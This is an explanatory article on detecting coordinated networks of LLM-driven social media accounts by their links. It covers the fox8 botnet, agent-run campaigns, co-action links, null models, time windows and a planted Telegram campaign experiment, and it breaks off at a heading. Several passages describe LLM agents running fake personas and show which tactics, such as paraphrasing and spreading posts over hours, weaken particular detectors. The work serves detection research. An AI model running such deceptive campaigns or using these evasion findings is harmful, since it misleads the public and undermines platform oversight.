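# Detecting coordinated networks of LLM-driven accounts by their links: collective classification and link-based clustering

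## What is being detected, and why accounts are judged together

An influence operation, or campaign, is an organised attempt to steer public debate while hiding who is behind it. On social media it usually uses accounts that pose as unconnected people. The operator is the person or organisation running the campaign. Campaign accounts are those the operator controls, whether a paid employee, a script or a language model writes the posts. Every other account is an ordinary account, even if its owner sincerely agrees with the campaign and repeats its slogans without pay.

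Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write the posts for such accounts, and have recently been used to choose the accounts' actions too. Accounts run this way are LLM-driven. Some LLM-driven accounts, such as a shop's customer-service bot, belong to no campaign, and some campaign accounts are run by paid human posters without an LLM. The task is to find the campaign accounts, and one family of methods tries to do this by using the links between accounts to judge them together instead of one at a time.

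Platforms disagree about what they are looking for. Meta uses the name "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. Twitter's 2018 definition of an information operation required a reliable connection to a government or state-linked actor. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, gives an example of how such differences affect enforcement. Google and Twitter took down parts of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Reddit found the same campaign's content low-quality and one-sided, but did not count it as a violation of its rules.

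### Coordination need not be fake or harmful

Researchers mostly define coordination as something they can measure, such as unexpected similarity between accounts, accounts taking the same action within minutes of each other, or what one group calls a "surprising lack of independence". These definitions don't require deceit or harm, and Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harmfulness as separate properties that a coordinated group may or may not have.

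In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then not turn up, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them because they used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook users. Participants in the Arab Spring protests hid their identities to avoid government reprisals, so their coordination was inauthentic, but its aims were largely harmless. Some hate groups are harmful but open about who they are. Fans of a football team may act almost in unison without any plan.

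This makes detection difficult, because an outside observer sees the actions, while the actors can conceal who they are and what they want. Mannocci and colleagues therefore split the work into detection, which finds groups that act together, and characterisation, which assesses whether a group is fake, harmful or centrally run. A link-based method does only the detection. A tight group it finds may be a campaign or a fan club, and another method is needed to tell which.

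### Who decides what the account does

For detection by links, who writes an account's text matters less than who, or what, chooses its actions. A person may use a model as a writing aid and do the rest by hand. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of users, probably in China, whom the company had banned. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) adds that they drafted comments and cartoons about American data centres and tariffs, apparently to little effect. A script can fetch text from the model and post it by a fixed rule, with nobody reading it first. An agent is a language model with a goal and access to tools such as a web browser, and it chooses its own next step, such as whom to follow, which post to answer and when.

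Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks to African democracies, arrange the possibilities on a ladder of four levels:

1. AI-assisted content production: people use models to create, translate, summarise or vary political messages.
2. Coordinated synthetic personas: many accounts keep distinct identities and push aligned content, and people still direct most of what they do.
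3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning: agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less human supervision.
4. Goal-revising swarms: agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves. The authors regard this level as speculative.

The ladder builds on *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026. That paper defined a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat their own version of these properties as matters of degree. They don't count a flood of AI-written political posts by itself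 as a swarm, or a set of accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule, or a team of people who run many accounts with a model's help.

On the lower two levels, a person or a script largely fixes the pattern of follows, reposts and timings, and the model changes only the words. Higher up, the model also generates the pattern of actions, which can differ from account to account. This worries Schroeder, Cha and colleagues because detectors of coordination generally look for activity so similar across accounts that it is unlikely to be independent, and agents with varied slang and uneven posting rhythms produce less of that similarity.

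Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to appear before fully automatic campaigns. In a mixed operation, influencers, activists or apparently ordinary citizens select AI-written material, edit it and pass it on under their own names. An account that the operator does not control counts as ordinary, even if most of what it posts came from the campaign, and no detector handles this case well.

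### Two cases, three years apart

An early case is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that was exposed by its operator's mistake. ChatGPT refused some requests with a stock reply containing the words "as an AI language model", and the operator's software posted many of these replies as tweets. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, dating from October 2022 to April 2023. The phrase alone was weak evidence that an account was a bot, since 76 of the 100 accounts they checked by hand probably belonged to people quoting or sharing chatbot output. But some of the bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, and Yang and Menczer identified the network by collecting every account that linked to any of the three.

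The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies and posted a plausible mix of original tweets, replies and reposts, and most of the accounts were more than seven years old. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single probabilistic program set the type and frequency of each account's activity while ChatGPT wrote the text. If so, fox8 was a case of scripts posting model output, around the second level of the ladder. The case is also old, and Yang and Menczer expected later operators to stop posting refusals.

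In September 2026 a *New York Times* investigation reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel ran thousands of fake accounts with Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials told the *Times* that this was one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the message.

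One of the companies, the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye, disputes this description of its work. The investigation traced about 1,000 AI-run accounts to IntelEye, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek, and found them posting about the coming Israeli elections, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Co-founder Maor Sellek says the firm was running a defensive experiment. He says it bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at raising engagement. Because the accounts took both sides, a detector that sorted accounts by opinion would have split them into two opposing groups.

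It is unclear how common such campaigns are. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, a contractor's analysis of its own data, found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. It also found that the number of these accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and that the operators were not widely using agents to create accounts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating on a large scale. Neither finding contradicts the *Times*, which reported on particular groups and did not show that the agents revised their own goals. But both are reasons not to assume that the typical campaign account today is an agent.

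### How to score a detector

The same detector can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector flags 30 accounts, 15 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are campaign accounts: 15 of 30, or 0.50.
- Recall is the share of campaign accounts that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
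- The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that the detector flags by mistake: 15 of 980, or about 1.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low: here 0.60.

A false-positive rate of 1.5% sounds small, and yet half the flagged accounts are innocent. That happens whenever campaign accounts are rare.

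Most detectors give each account a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which accounts are flagged. Two further measures evaluate the whole ranking without fixing a threshold. For example, five accounts might be ranked from most to least suspicious as campaign, ordinary, ordinary, campaign, ordinary.

- ROC-AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one: here 4 of the 6 possible pairs are in the right order, so 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50.
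- Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each point in the ranking where a campaign account appears: here 1 of 1 and 2 of 4, so 0.75.

Replacing each ordinary account in the ranking with 100 ordinary accounts leaves ROC-AUC at 0.67 but lowers average precision to about 0.50, because 200 of them now rank above the second campaign account.

### One account, or one text, at a time

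Yang and Menczer tried the available single-account tools on fox8. Botometer, a well-established bot detector for Twitter, uses more than 1,000 features of an account to give it a score from 0 to 5. With the threshold at 2.5, its recall on the fox8 accounts was close to zero. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, which partly explains the result, but Yang and Menczer report that human experts who inspected the accounts individually could not easily tell what they were either.

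Text detectors did not do much better. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave near-zero probabilities of machine authorship even to the refusal messages, which certainly came from a model. OpenAI's classifier showed more promise. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and tested the result on the 1,140 fox8 accounts and an equal number of human ones, where the best threshold gave an F1 of 0.84. They then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly sampled Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them. If nearly all of the sampled accounts were human, as they believed, the false-positive rate was around 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the 250 had posted just one or two very short tweets; "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60, over the threshold of 52.7.

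These tools date from 2023, and their exact figures are a poor guide to newer ones, but the shortness of social media posts is still a problem. Even a perfect text detector would show only whether a model wrote a post, not whether an operator controls the account. People use models to translate or tidy up their own opinions, and a campaign can employ human writers.

### What the links add

A network is a set of accounts with links between some pairs of them. An interaction link records a direct act between two accounts, such as a follow, a reply or a repost. A co-action link joins two accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing the same post within a set time of each other, even if they never interacted. A network made of co-action links is called a coordination network.

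Links between accounts can reveal coordination even when no single share looks suspicious, because unrelated accounts are very unlikely to coincide repeatedly. Suppose that any ordinary account has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a particular article within a particular ten minutes. Two unrelated accounts both do so with probability 1 in 10,000. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 50 million pairs will coincide by chance, and a single coincidence is not useful evidence of coordination. The probability that two unrelated accounts coincide on three unrelated articles is 1 in a trillion, so chance should produce fewer than one such pair on the whole platform.

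This arithmetic holds only if the accounts are unrelated. Real people read the same newspapers and support the same parties, so they coincide far more often than independent accounts would. Mannocci and colleagues complain that the field still lacks well-defined null models, meaning agreed baselines for how much similarity to expect when nobody is coordinating.

The links between fox8 accounts were easy to see. Each account followed about 13 others in the botnet on average, with little variation, whereas follower counts that arise naturally are much more uneven. Yang and Menczer also compared replies in the botnet with replies among 7,972 other accounts that had posted the giveaway phrase and so shared at least an interest in AI. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, against 0.016% within the comparison group, and replies between the two groups were extremely rare.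 When accounts of the same class link to each other more than chance predicts, the pattern is called homophily. The opposite, heterophily, would describe campaign accounts that link mainly to ordinary ones. Even in fox8, most pairs of accounts had never exchanged a reply, so examining the replies of a single pair would usually have revealed nothing.

A network of eight accounts can illustrate the two main ways to use such a pattern. Accounts A, B, C and D keep sharing the same articles within minutes of each other, which gives the links A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and C–D. E, F and G are friends who reply to one another. H has one link to A and one to F.

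Link-based clustering divides the network by its links alone, with no labelled examples. It would separate A, B, C and D from E, F and G, and assign H to one of the two groups with low confidence. It would not indicate which group, if either, is a campaign.

Collective classification starts from a few known labels, called seed labels. Suppose a platform has already exposed A as a campaign account, and E is known to be genuine. B and C look like campaign accounts because they are linked to A. D has no link to A, but it is linked to B and C, so it becomes suspect too, which in turn makes B and C more suspect. The method infers all the labels jointly, with each depending on those inferred for its neighbours. F and G are classified as genuine, and H, with one neighbour of each kind, stays uncertain.

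Both families of methods rely on campaign accounts linking to each other, or acting alike, more than ordinary accounts do. Fox8 fits, though less clearly than you would expect from the reply figures, because its accounts also followed many outsiders, replied to them and liked their posts. Yang and Menczer thought a clustering method could find Fox8 from its shared websites, hashtags and mutual replies. They did not run one, and they warned that the same signals might not work for other botnets. Ordinary accounts also cluster, as the friends E, F and G do.

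The links must also last long enough for a method to learn them. Mannocci and colleagues describe state-sponsored campaigns that run for years while changing their tactics, topics and targets, and others that use disposable accounts, which the operator drops after they serve their purpose. A seed label from an account that a platform removed last year is useful only if the operator's current accounts still behave somewhat like it.

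## Choosing the links between accounts

The first step in clustering or labeling a network is to decide what counts as a link between accounts. This was easy for the Fox8 network because its accounts followed and replied to each other. An operator who wants accounts to seem unrelated can keep them from interacting, and then they can be linked only by similar behavior.

### Direct contact and shared behaviour

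Interaction links show who contacts whom, so they are useful for finding the people a campaign targets, but they are weaker evidence of who belongs to it. Weber and Neumann (2021) point out in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* that follower lists take a lot of resources to collect and soon lose their meaning unless the accounts keep interacting. Replies are more current, but they can express contempt as well as support.

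In the studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed, the most common co-action link joins accounts that reposted the same post. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) uses this link and four others: sharing the same URL, using the same hashtag, posting similar text, and quickly reposting the same source account. The table compares the main types. Its last column concerns outside researchers, because a platform can observe all of them.

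| Link | What it can reveal | What it misses or mistakes | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Standing ties, like those in fox8 | Accounts that avoid each other; old ties with no activity behind them | Follower lists, which are slow and costly to collect |
| Reply or mention | Conversations, and whom a group targets | Hostile replies look like friendly ones | Whole conversations, which are hard to collect on Twitter |
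| Same repost | Amplification of particular posts | Viral posts join strangers | A complete record of reposts |
| Same URL | Promotion of a website | Readers of the same newspaper | Public posts |
| Same hashtag | Attempts to push or flood a topic | Hashtags that merely name the topic | Public posts |
| Same or similar text | Copied messages | Share buttons that produce identical posts | Public posts and a measure of similarity |
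| Same image | Shared campaign material | Popular memes | The image files themselves |
| Same timing | Software that posts from many accounts at once | Busy accounts that coincide by chance | Exact timestamps |

Linking accounts that post the same image or text also requires a definition of "the same". Twitter gave every uploaded image a new address, so *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) reduced each image to a list of 384 numbers describing its colours. Slightly cropped or brightened copies still matched. For text, *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The next section covers how well each type of link works when a language model writes the posts.

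Requiring several coincidences at once can strengthen a weak link. Thousands of people use #auspol because it is the usual tag for Australian politics, but few unrelated people post the same five hashtags in the same order on the same day. Pacheco and colleagues applied this stricter rule to tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections and found 1,809 accounts that met it on at least one day. The largest group on 22 October had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president after gun deaths. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also reports a cluster that shared identical hashtag sequences. However, Mannocci and colleagues note that such strict rules miss looser coordination.

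Some links exist only in records that outsiders rarely have. Pacheco and colleagues also looked for accounts that had used the same Twitter handle at different times, a sign of handle hijacking or of personas moving between accounts. They could do this because their university ran the bot detector Botometer, whose request log held 54 million dated records of handles. Abuse reports, which groups can file together to silence someone, are normally visible only to the platform. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, warn that reposts dominate the research, while URLs and mentions get much less attention. Detectors and the tests used to evaluate them are therefore biased towards campaigns that work by reposting.

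### From shared actions to a weighted network

Pacheco and colleagues set out a procedure that much later work follows:

1. Select accounts with enough activity to compare.
2. List which items (posts, URLs, hashtags) each account shared.
3. Link accounts that share items, and weight each link by how similar their lists are.
4. Drop the weak links.
5. Look for groups in what remains.

Weber and Neumann add time windows to this approach. They first convert all posts to a common format, so a single network can include accounts from Twitter, Facebook and Tumblr.

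The first step, choosing which accounts to compare, loses many campaign accounts. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) studied nine campaigns that a platform had exposed. They kept an account only if it had at least ten posts of the relevant kind and had used at least ten different items that were each used by ten or more accounts. About half of the 9,822 campaign accounts passed, or about a third if one large campaign from the United Arab Emirates is left out. The rest had too little activity to compare, and the reported accuracy figures don't cover them.

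In the third step, a shared obscure post should count for more than a shared viral one. The usual remedy is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a weighting scheme borrowed from text search. If there are N accounts and n(j) of them shared item j, the rarity weight of the item is

idf(j) = ln(1 + N / n(j))

If account a shared item j a total of c(a, j) times, its entry for that item is

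x(a, j) = c(a, j) × idf(j)

The entries for all items form a vector, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

s(a, b) = Σ x(a, j) x(b, j) ÷ ( √Σ x(a, j)² × √Σ x(b, j)² )

where each sum runs over all items j. The result is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they share the same items in the same proportions.

Among 1,000 accounts, a viral post that 500 reposted has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, and an obscure post that five reposted has a weight of ln 201, or 5.30. Suppose two accounts each reposted one viral post and one obscure post. If they have only the obscure post in common, their similarity is 0.96. If they have only the viral post in common, it is 0.04. Without the weighting, it would be 0.50 in either case.

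Pacheco and colleagues used these weights on 11,669 accounts that discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war and a target of disinformation. They kept the 0.5% of links with the highest similarity and highlighted two groups, one that reposted messages supporting the organisation and another that reposted attacks on it. The 0.5% cut-off was a judgement call, as is usual. Mannocci and colleagues object that researchers tend to choose cut-offs without much theory, and that a cut-off that suits one dataset may not suit another.

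Some methods count matching posts instead of comparing vectors, and they need a separate correction for how much each account publishes. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes synthetic campaigns inserted into the records of up to 195 real Telegram channels that cover world politics. In the first tests, raw counts ranked large news channels above the campaign channels, because outlets that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. The solution was to divide by volume:

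w = c / √(n₁ n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts that the two channels published. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 200 matches have a weight of 200/2,000, or 0.10. A campaign channel in the experiment published ten ordinary posts and four campaign posts a day, or 98 posts a week, 28 of them for the campaign. If all 28 have a match in a second such channel, the weight is 28/98, or 0.29. The campaign pair therefore ranks above the news pair by corrected weight, even though it has only 28 matches to the news pair's 200.

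Dividing by volume measures what share of an account's output is coordinated, so it can give a low weight to the link between two busy accounts even when they take part in the same campaign. If the campaign channels published about 46 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, the same 28 matches would give a weight of only 0.08, below that of the news channels.

### How much overlap chance explains

The simplest null model, or chance baseline, assumes that accounts choose at random. If two accounts each repost 100 out of 10,000 available posts, each of the first account's choices has a 1 in 100 chance of being among the second's, so the two accounts share one post on average. Fewer than one pair in 250 would share five or more, so an analyst might reasonably call such a pair suspicious.

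But people don't choose posts at random, and a few posts attract most attention. Suppose each account takes half of its 100 reposts from the 100 most popular posts and half from the remaining 9,900. The two accounts now share about 25 posts on average, because 50 × 50 ÷ 100 is 25 and the unpopular posts add only about 0.25. The simple baseline would flag almost every pair on the platform.

A better null model keeps the popularity of each item and the activity of each account, and randomises only who shared what. Pacheco and colleagues proposed this in 2020, and Silva and colleagues have now built it. Imagine a table with one row for every time an account used an item. Shuffling the item column gives each account a random set of items, but every account still has as many rows as before and every item is still as popular. In practice a full shuffle for every comparison is too slow, so they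 approximate it by sampling. For each pair they draw 100,000 chance similarities and calculate

p = (1 + number of chance similarities at least as high as the real one) / (1 + 100,000)

A small p-value means that activity and popularity alone would rarely make two accounts so similar. An analyst can therefore filter links by p-value instead of raw similarity.

In data on a Cuban campaign, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, but very different p-values. For the less active pair, p was below 0.01. For the more active pair, it was above 0.9, which means that most random pairs with the same activity would have been more similar. Two accounts that use hundreds of hashtags from the same conversation both resemble the conversation as a whole, and therefore each other. Under the null model, the typical similarity of two equally active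 accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. Any fixed cut-off on similarity would therefore flag many people just for posting often.

Silva and colleagues combined the p-values for reposts, hashtags and URLs into one score per account. The best of their eight variants had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.75 over the nine campaigns. It was nearly perfect on a Venezuelan campaign and reached 0.97 on the Cuban one, but it scored 0.34 on one Iranian campaign, where ordinary accounts were usually rated more suspicious than the campaign's. The researchers compared the variants only with each other, so we don't yet know whether the null model finds more campaign accounts than plain cosine similarity, or how many more.

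The null model also assumes that all accounts draw on the same pool of items. Football fans and followers of Iranian politics draw on different pools, so two football fans can easily share more items than the shuffled table predicts. Shuffling only within groups that have a common interest would correct for this, but it could also hide a campaign that makes up most of such a group. The popularity figures already have a similar problem, because they come from data that may include the campaign. A large campaign can make its own posts popular enough for its overlap to look normal.

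### The time window

Two reposts of the same article a minute apart are better evidence of coordination than two reposts a week apart. Most methods therefore count a co-action only if both acts fall within a set time window, and Mannocci and colleagues found windows from one second to more than a week in the literature. Researchers also place the windows differently. Adjacent windows divide time into consecutive blocks, so with hour-long windows, acts at 10:59 and 11:01 fall into different blocks and don't count as a co-action. Overlapping windows catch most such cases but require more computation. Windows can also start at each relevant act.

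Changing the length of the time window can change most of the list of suspects. Weber and Neumann searched tweets about a regional Australian election for groups of accounts that often reposted the same posts. A 15-minute window gave 633 accounts and a one-day window gave 815, but only 100 accounts were on both lists. They repeated the search on the 2016 tweets of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts during that year's US election. The 15-minute window gave 113 accounts and the one-day window gave 69, with 25 in common. Accounts found with the shorter window can drop out with the longer one because the method keeps only groups whose links are heavier than the network's average, and that average changes with the window.

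Weber and Neumann had labels for only a few accounts in the Australian data, and every account in the Russian data belonged to the operation, so they could not tell which window best separated campaign accounts from ordinary ones. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested windows of 10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours and 1 day on 14 campaigns with labelled accounts. In each window they linked accounts that had reposted the same post, and weighted the link by the number of posts in common. They then merged each window's network with the next one's and divided the result with Louvain, a clustering algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. They used the labels only to check the resulting groups.

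Longer windows produced many more groups. In a campaign from Ecuador, the average number of groups rose from 2.3 with a 10-second window to 538 with a one-day window. The groups hardly grew relative to the size of the dataset, though, so a longer window mostly revealed new groups rather than merging existing ones.

Precision, the share of a group's members that belonged to the campaign, was often very high in the shortest windows. It generally fell as the windows lengthened, because longer windows linked the campaign to more of the ordinary users who had reposted the same content. But the precision figures cover only windows in which campaign accounts formed the majority of at least one group. More than 80% of even the short windows contained such a group in the campaigns labelled Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria, while almost none did in an Armenian and a Venezuelan campaign. Someone who used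 only a 10-second window would have seen very little of the slower Armenian and Venezuelan campaigns, and could not have known this from the high precision.

Panayiotou and colleagues compared adjacent time windows with windows that overlapped by 50% and by 80%, and found that precision and recall stayed about the same. This may be partly because they had already merged neighbouring windows, which recovers many of the pairs that a boundary would otherwise separate. Their recall measure is also lenient, because it counts a campaign account as found if it appears in any group, even one full of ordinary users, and Louvain puts every linked account into some group. The experiment covers only reposts and one clustering algorithm, and links through hashtags or images may differ in their timing.

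They also found that groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts did not necessarily have strong links, since the members might share only a single repost within a short window. The fourth step of the procedure, dropping weak links, can therefore discard such groups if it keeps only the heaviest links.

Long windows also take more time to search. In *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (Weber and Falzon, 2021), searching 1.5 million tweets about the 2020 Republican National Convention for shared reposts took under five minutes with a 10-second window and almost nine hours with a 15-minute one. The paper also describes an error that comes from combining windows over a long period. If A and B share one URL in January, and B and C share a different one in June, the combined network puts A and C in the same group, although only B connects them.

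Even with a short window, one of two linked accounts may not be taking part in the coordination. In the convention data, one account reposted the same posts as the official @TrumpWarRoom account 74 times, always after it and within ten seconds. Weber and Falzon call such accounts cheerleaders and note that the account they boost may not know about them. An ordinary co-action link has no direction, so it doesn't record which account acted first. Keeping the order lets an analyst distinguish an account that leads from one that follows it.

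### Choosing a window when the tempo is unknown

An investigator looking for a new campaign usually has no labels and doesn't know how quickly its accounts act. The results of Panayiotou and colleagues suggest running several windows, such as one minute, one hour and one day, and reading them differently. Manual checks can start with groups that appear within a minute. A group that appears only within a day may be a slow campaign, but it needs more supporting evidence because more of its members are likely to be ordinary users. Adjacent windows are probably good enough if neighbouring ones are merged, and the computing time saved can be used to test more window lengths.

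Iannucci and colleagues avoid the fixed window altogether. In their method every shared act counts, but it counts for less the longer the gap between the two accounts:

w(u, v) = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n(k) − 1)

The sum runs over the items k that accounts u and v both shared and over the time gaps Δt between one account's act and the other's next matching act. Here n(k) is the number of accounts that shared item k, so popular items again count for less. The decay rate β sets how fast the weight falls as the gap grows. If β is 0.1 per minute, the weight falls to 90% for a gap of one minute and to about 0.2% for a gap of an hour.

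To choose β without labels, they try a range of values and keep the one with the highest modularity. Modularity measures how much denser the links within groups are than they would be in a random network. Each type of link gets its own β, because people may repost within minutes but take days to pick up a hashtag.

They ranked 20 detectors on 26 labelled datasets by how pure the groups were, giving more weight to large groups. Their combination of four link types came first, with an average rank of 3.12. The decay alone did not explain this result. With hashtags as the only link, a method with a fixed sliding window had an average rank of 5.58, ahead of the decay method at 8.81. With mentions the figures were 3.38 and 8.00, and with URLs the two methods were about level. The main advantage of the decay is therefore that it doesn't require guessing the tempo in advance, though a fixed window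 based on a good guess can still do better.

For campaigns that act in bursts over weeks, Weber and Neumann carry links forward from one window to the next at a reduced weight. If each step halves the weight, a link from three windows ago counts for an eighth of its original weight. Links between accounts that coordinate repeatedly build up weight, while a link from a single coincidence fades.

None of these methods can show whether the timescale it selects is that of a campaign. Modularity may be highest at the timescale on which a fan club posts, and, as Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge, clustering by modularity always divides the accounts into groups, even if the links between them arose by chance. Each window or decay rate therefore needs its own chance baseline, since two busy accounts that almost never coincide within a minute may do so every day within 24 hours. The null model of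 Silva and colleagues ignores timing, so an analyst would have to extend it or run it separately on the data from each window.

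## Which links survive when a language model writes the posts

Before chatbots, researchers had an economic reason to expect campaign accounts to repeat themselves. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), a study of campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, argues that people paid to run fake accounts have no personal interest in the cause, so they put little work into distinct personas or varied behaviour. Their employers usually lack the resources to make them do better. This would make patterns of shared messages hard to camouflage.

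A language model can reword a message a thousand times at almost no cost, which removes much of the economic reason for reusing text. But the study also points out that any information campaign has to coordinate its messages. If ten accounts push the same rumour in different words, a detector that compares meanings might find them where one that compares words cannot.

### Planting campaigns in real data

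Measuring which links survive requires data in which the campaign's accounts are known. Telegram publishes no takedown data, so *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis) planted invented campaigns in records of up to 195 real channels, which are feeds that one publisher broadcasts to many subscribers. The records date from June and July 2025, and the researchers posted nothing on Telegram.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Each campaign channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the headlines as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a made-up claim. Some claims contained distinctive names, such as that of an invented relief group accused of diverting aid convoys. Others were vague, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a Chinese model that anyone can download, generated the text.

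Across the 20 configurations, the channels copied one text, paraphrased it, paraphrased it in a mix of English and Russian, or restated the claim in their borrowed voices (the "persona" style). They posted within five minutes of a set time or spread their posts over six hours. Some campaigns included a web link, and some ran during the first two weeks of the June war between Iran and Israel, when real channels were busiest. Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated each configuration three times and averaged the results.

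Five detectors then scored every channel, each using a different kind of co-action link:

- Identical text: two channels post the same text within an hour.
- Same URL: two channels post the same web address within an hour.
- Synchrony: two channels post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity predicts.
- Word overlap: two posts within six hours have a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.6, counting single words and two-word phrases.
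- Similar meaning: two posts within six hours have sentence embeddings with a similarity of at least 0.85.

The detectors that match posts score each channel by summing its five strongest links, after the correction for volume described in the previous section.

### Words, web addresses and timing

The table gives the ROC-AUC of each detector on seven of the 20 configurations. The campaigns had ten channels, four campaign posts per channel per day and no web link, except where the first column lists a different setting.

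| Campaign | Identical text | Same URL | Synchrony | Word overlap | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, with a web link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
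| Paraphrased, over six hours, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Persona, over six hours, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Linking channels by identical text found every copied campaign, but the score fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel wrote its own version. Most of these scores are below 0.50, so the campaign channels looked slightly more independent than the real ones, presumably because real outlets sometimes publish the same text. Linking channels by synchronized posting scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when the channels posted together, and between 0.42 and 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours.

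Spreading the posts out harmed detectors that match content much less. Two posts placed at random within six hours have about a 3 in 10 chance of falling within an hour of each other, but only a 1 in 180 chance of falling in the same two-minute slot. The identical-text and same-URL detectors therefore still had plenty of matches. Shared URLs exposed a campaign perfectly even when its posts were paraphrased and spread out, so they remain valuable against any operator who needs to send readers to a website.

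Word overlap came out in between. A paraphrase usually keeps proper names, and TF-IDF gives a rare name a high weight, so the detector still scored at least 0.86 on ten-channel campaigns outside the war weeks when their claims contained names. The score dropped to 0.74 for a paraphrased campaign with a vague claim and to 0.81 for a paraphrased campaign during the war. Small campaigns were even harder to detect, because a channel in a five-channel campaign has only four partners, so at most four of the five links that make up its score can be campaign links.

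### Comparing meanings

The fifth detector uses the text embeddings introduced in the previous section. "A new aid route opens on Friday" and "Relief convoys will get another corridor by the weekend" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be similar. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a multilingual model, which gives an English post and its Russian translation similar embeddings. They embedded every original post, compared posts from different channels by cosine similarity, and counted a similarity of 0.85 or above as a match. They turned the matches into link weights and scores as they did for the other detectors.

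This detector reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on every campaign with four campaign posts per channel per day, including those whose channels paraphrased, used two languages or spread their posts over six hours. Precision among the top k channels, where k is the number of channels in the campaign, was at least 0.87.

In the experiment, all versions of a message were posted within six hours, which is also the width of the detector's window, so the detector could compare any two of them. Detecting a campaign that repeats its claims over days would require a longer window, which would also produce more chance matches between channels that follow the same story.

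### Why quiet campaigns sink below news aggregators

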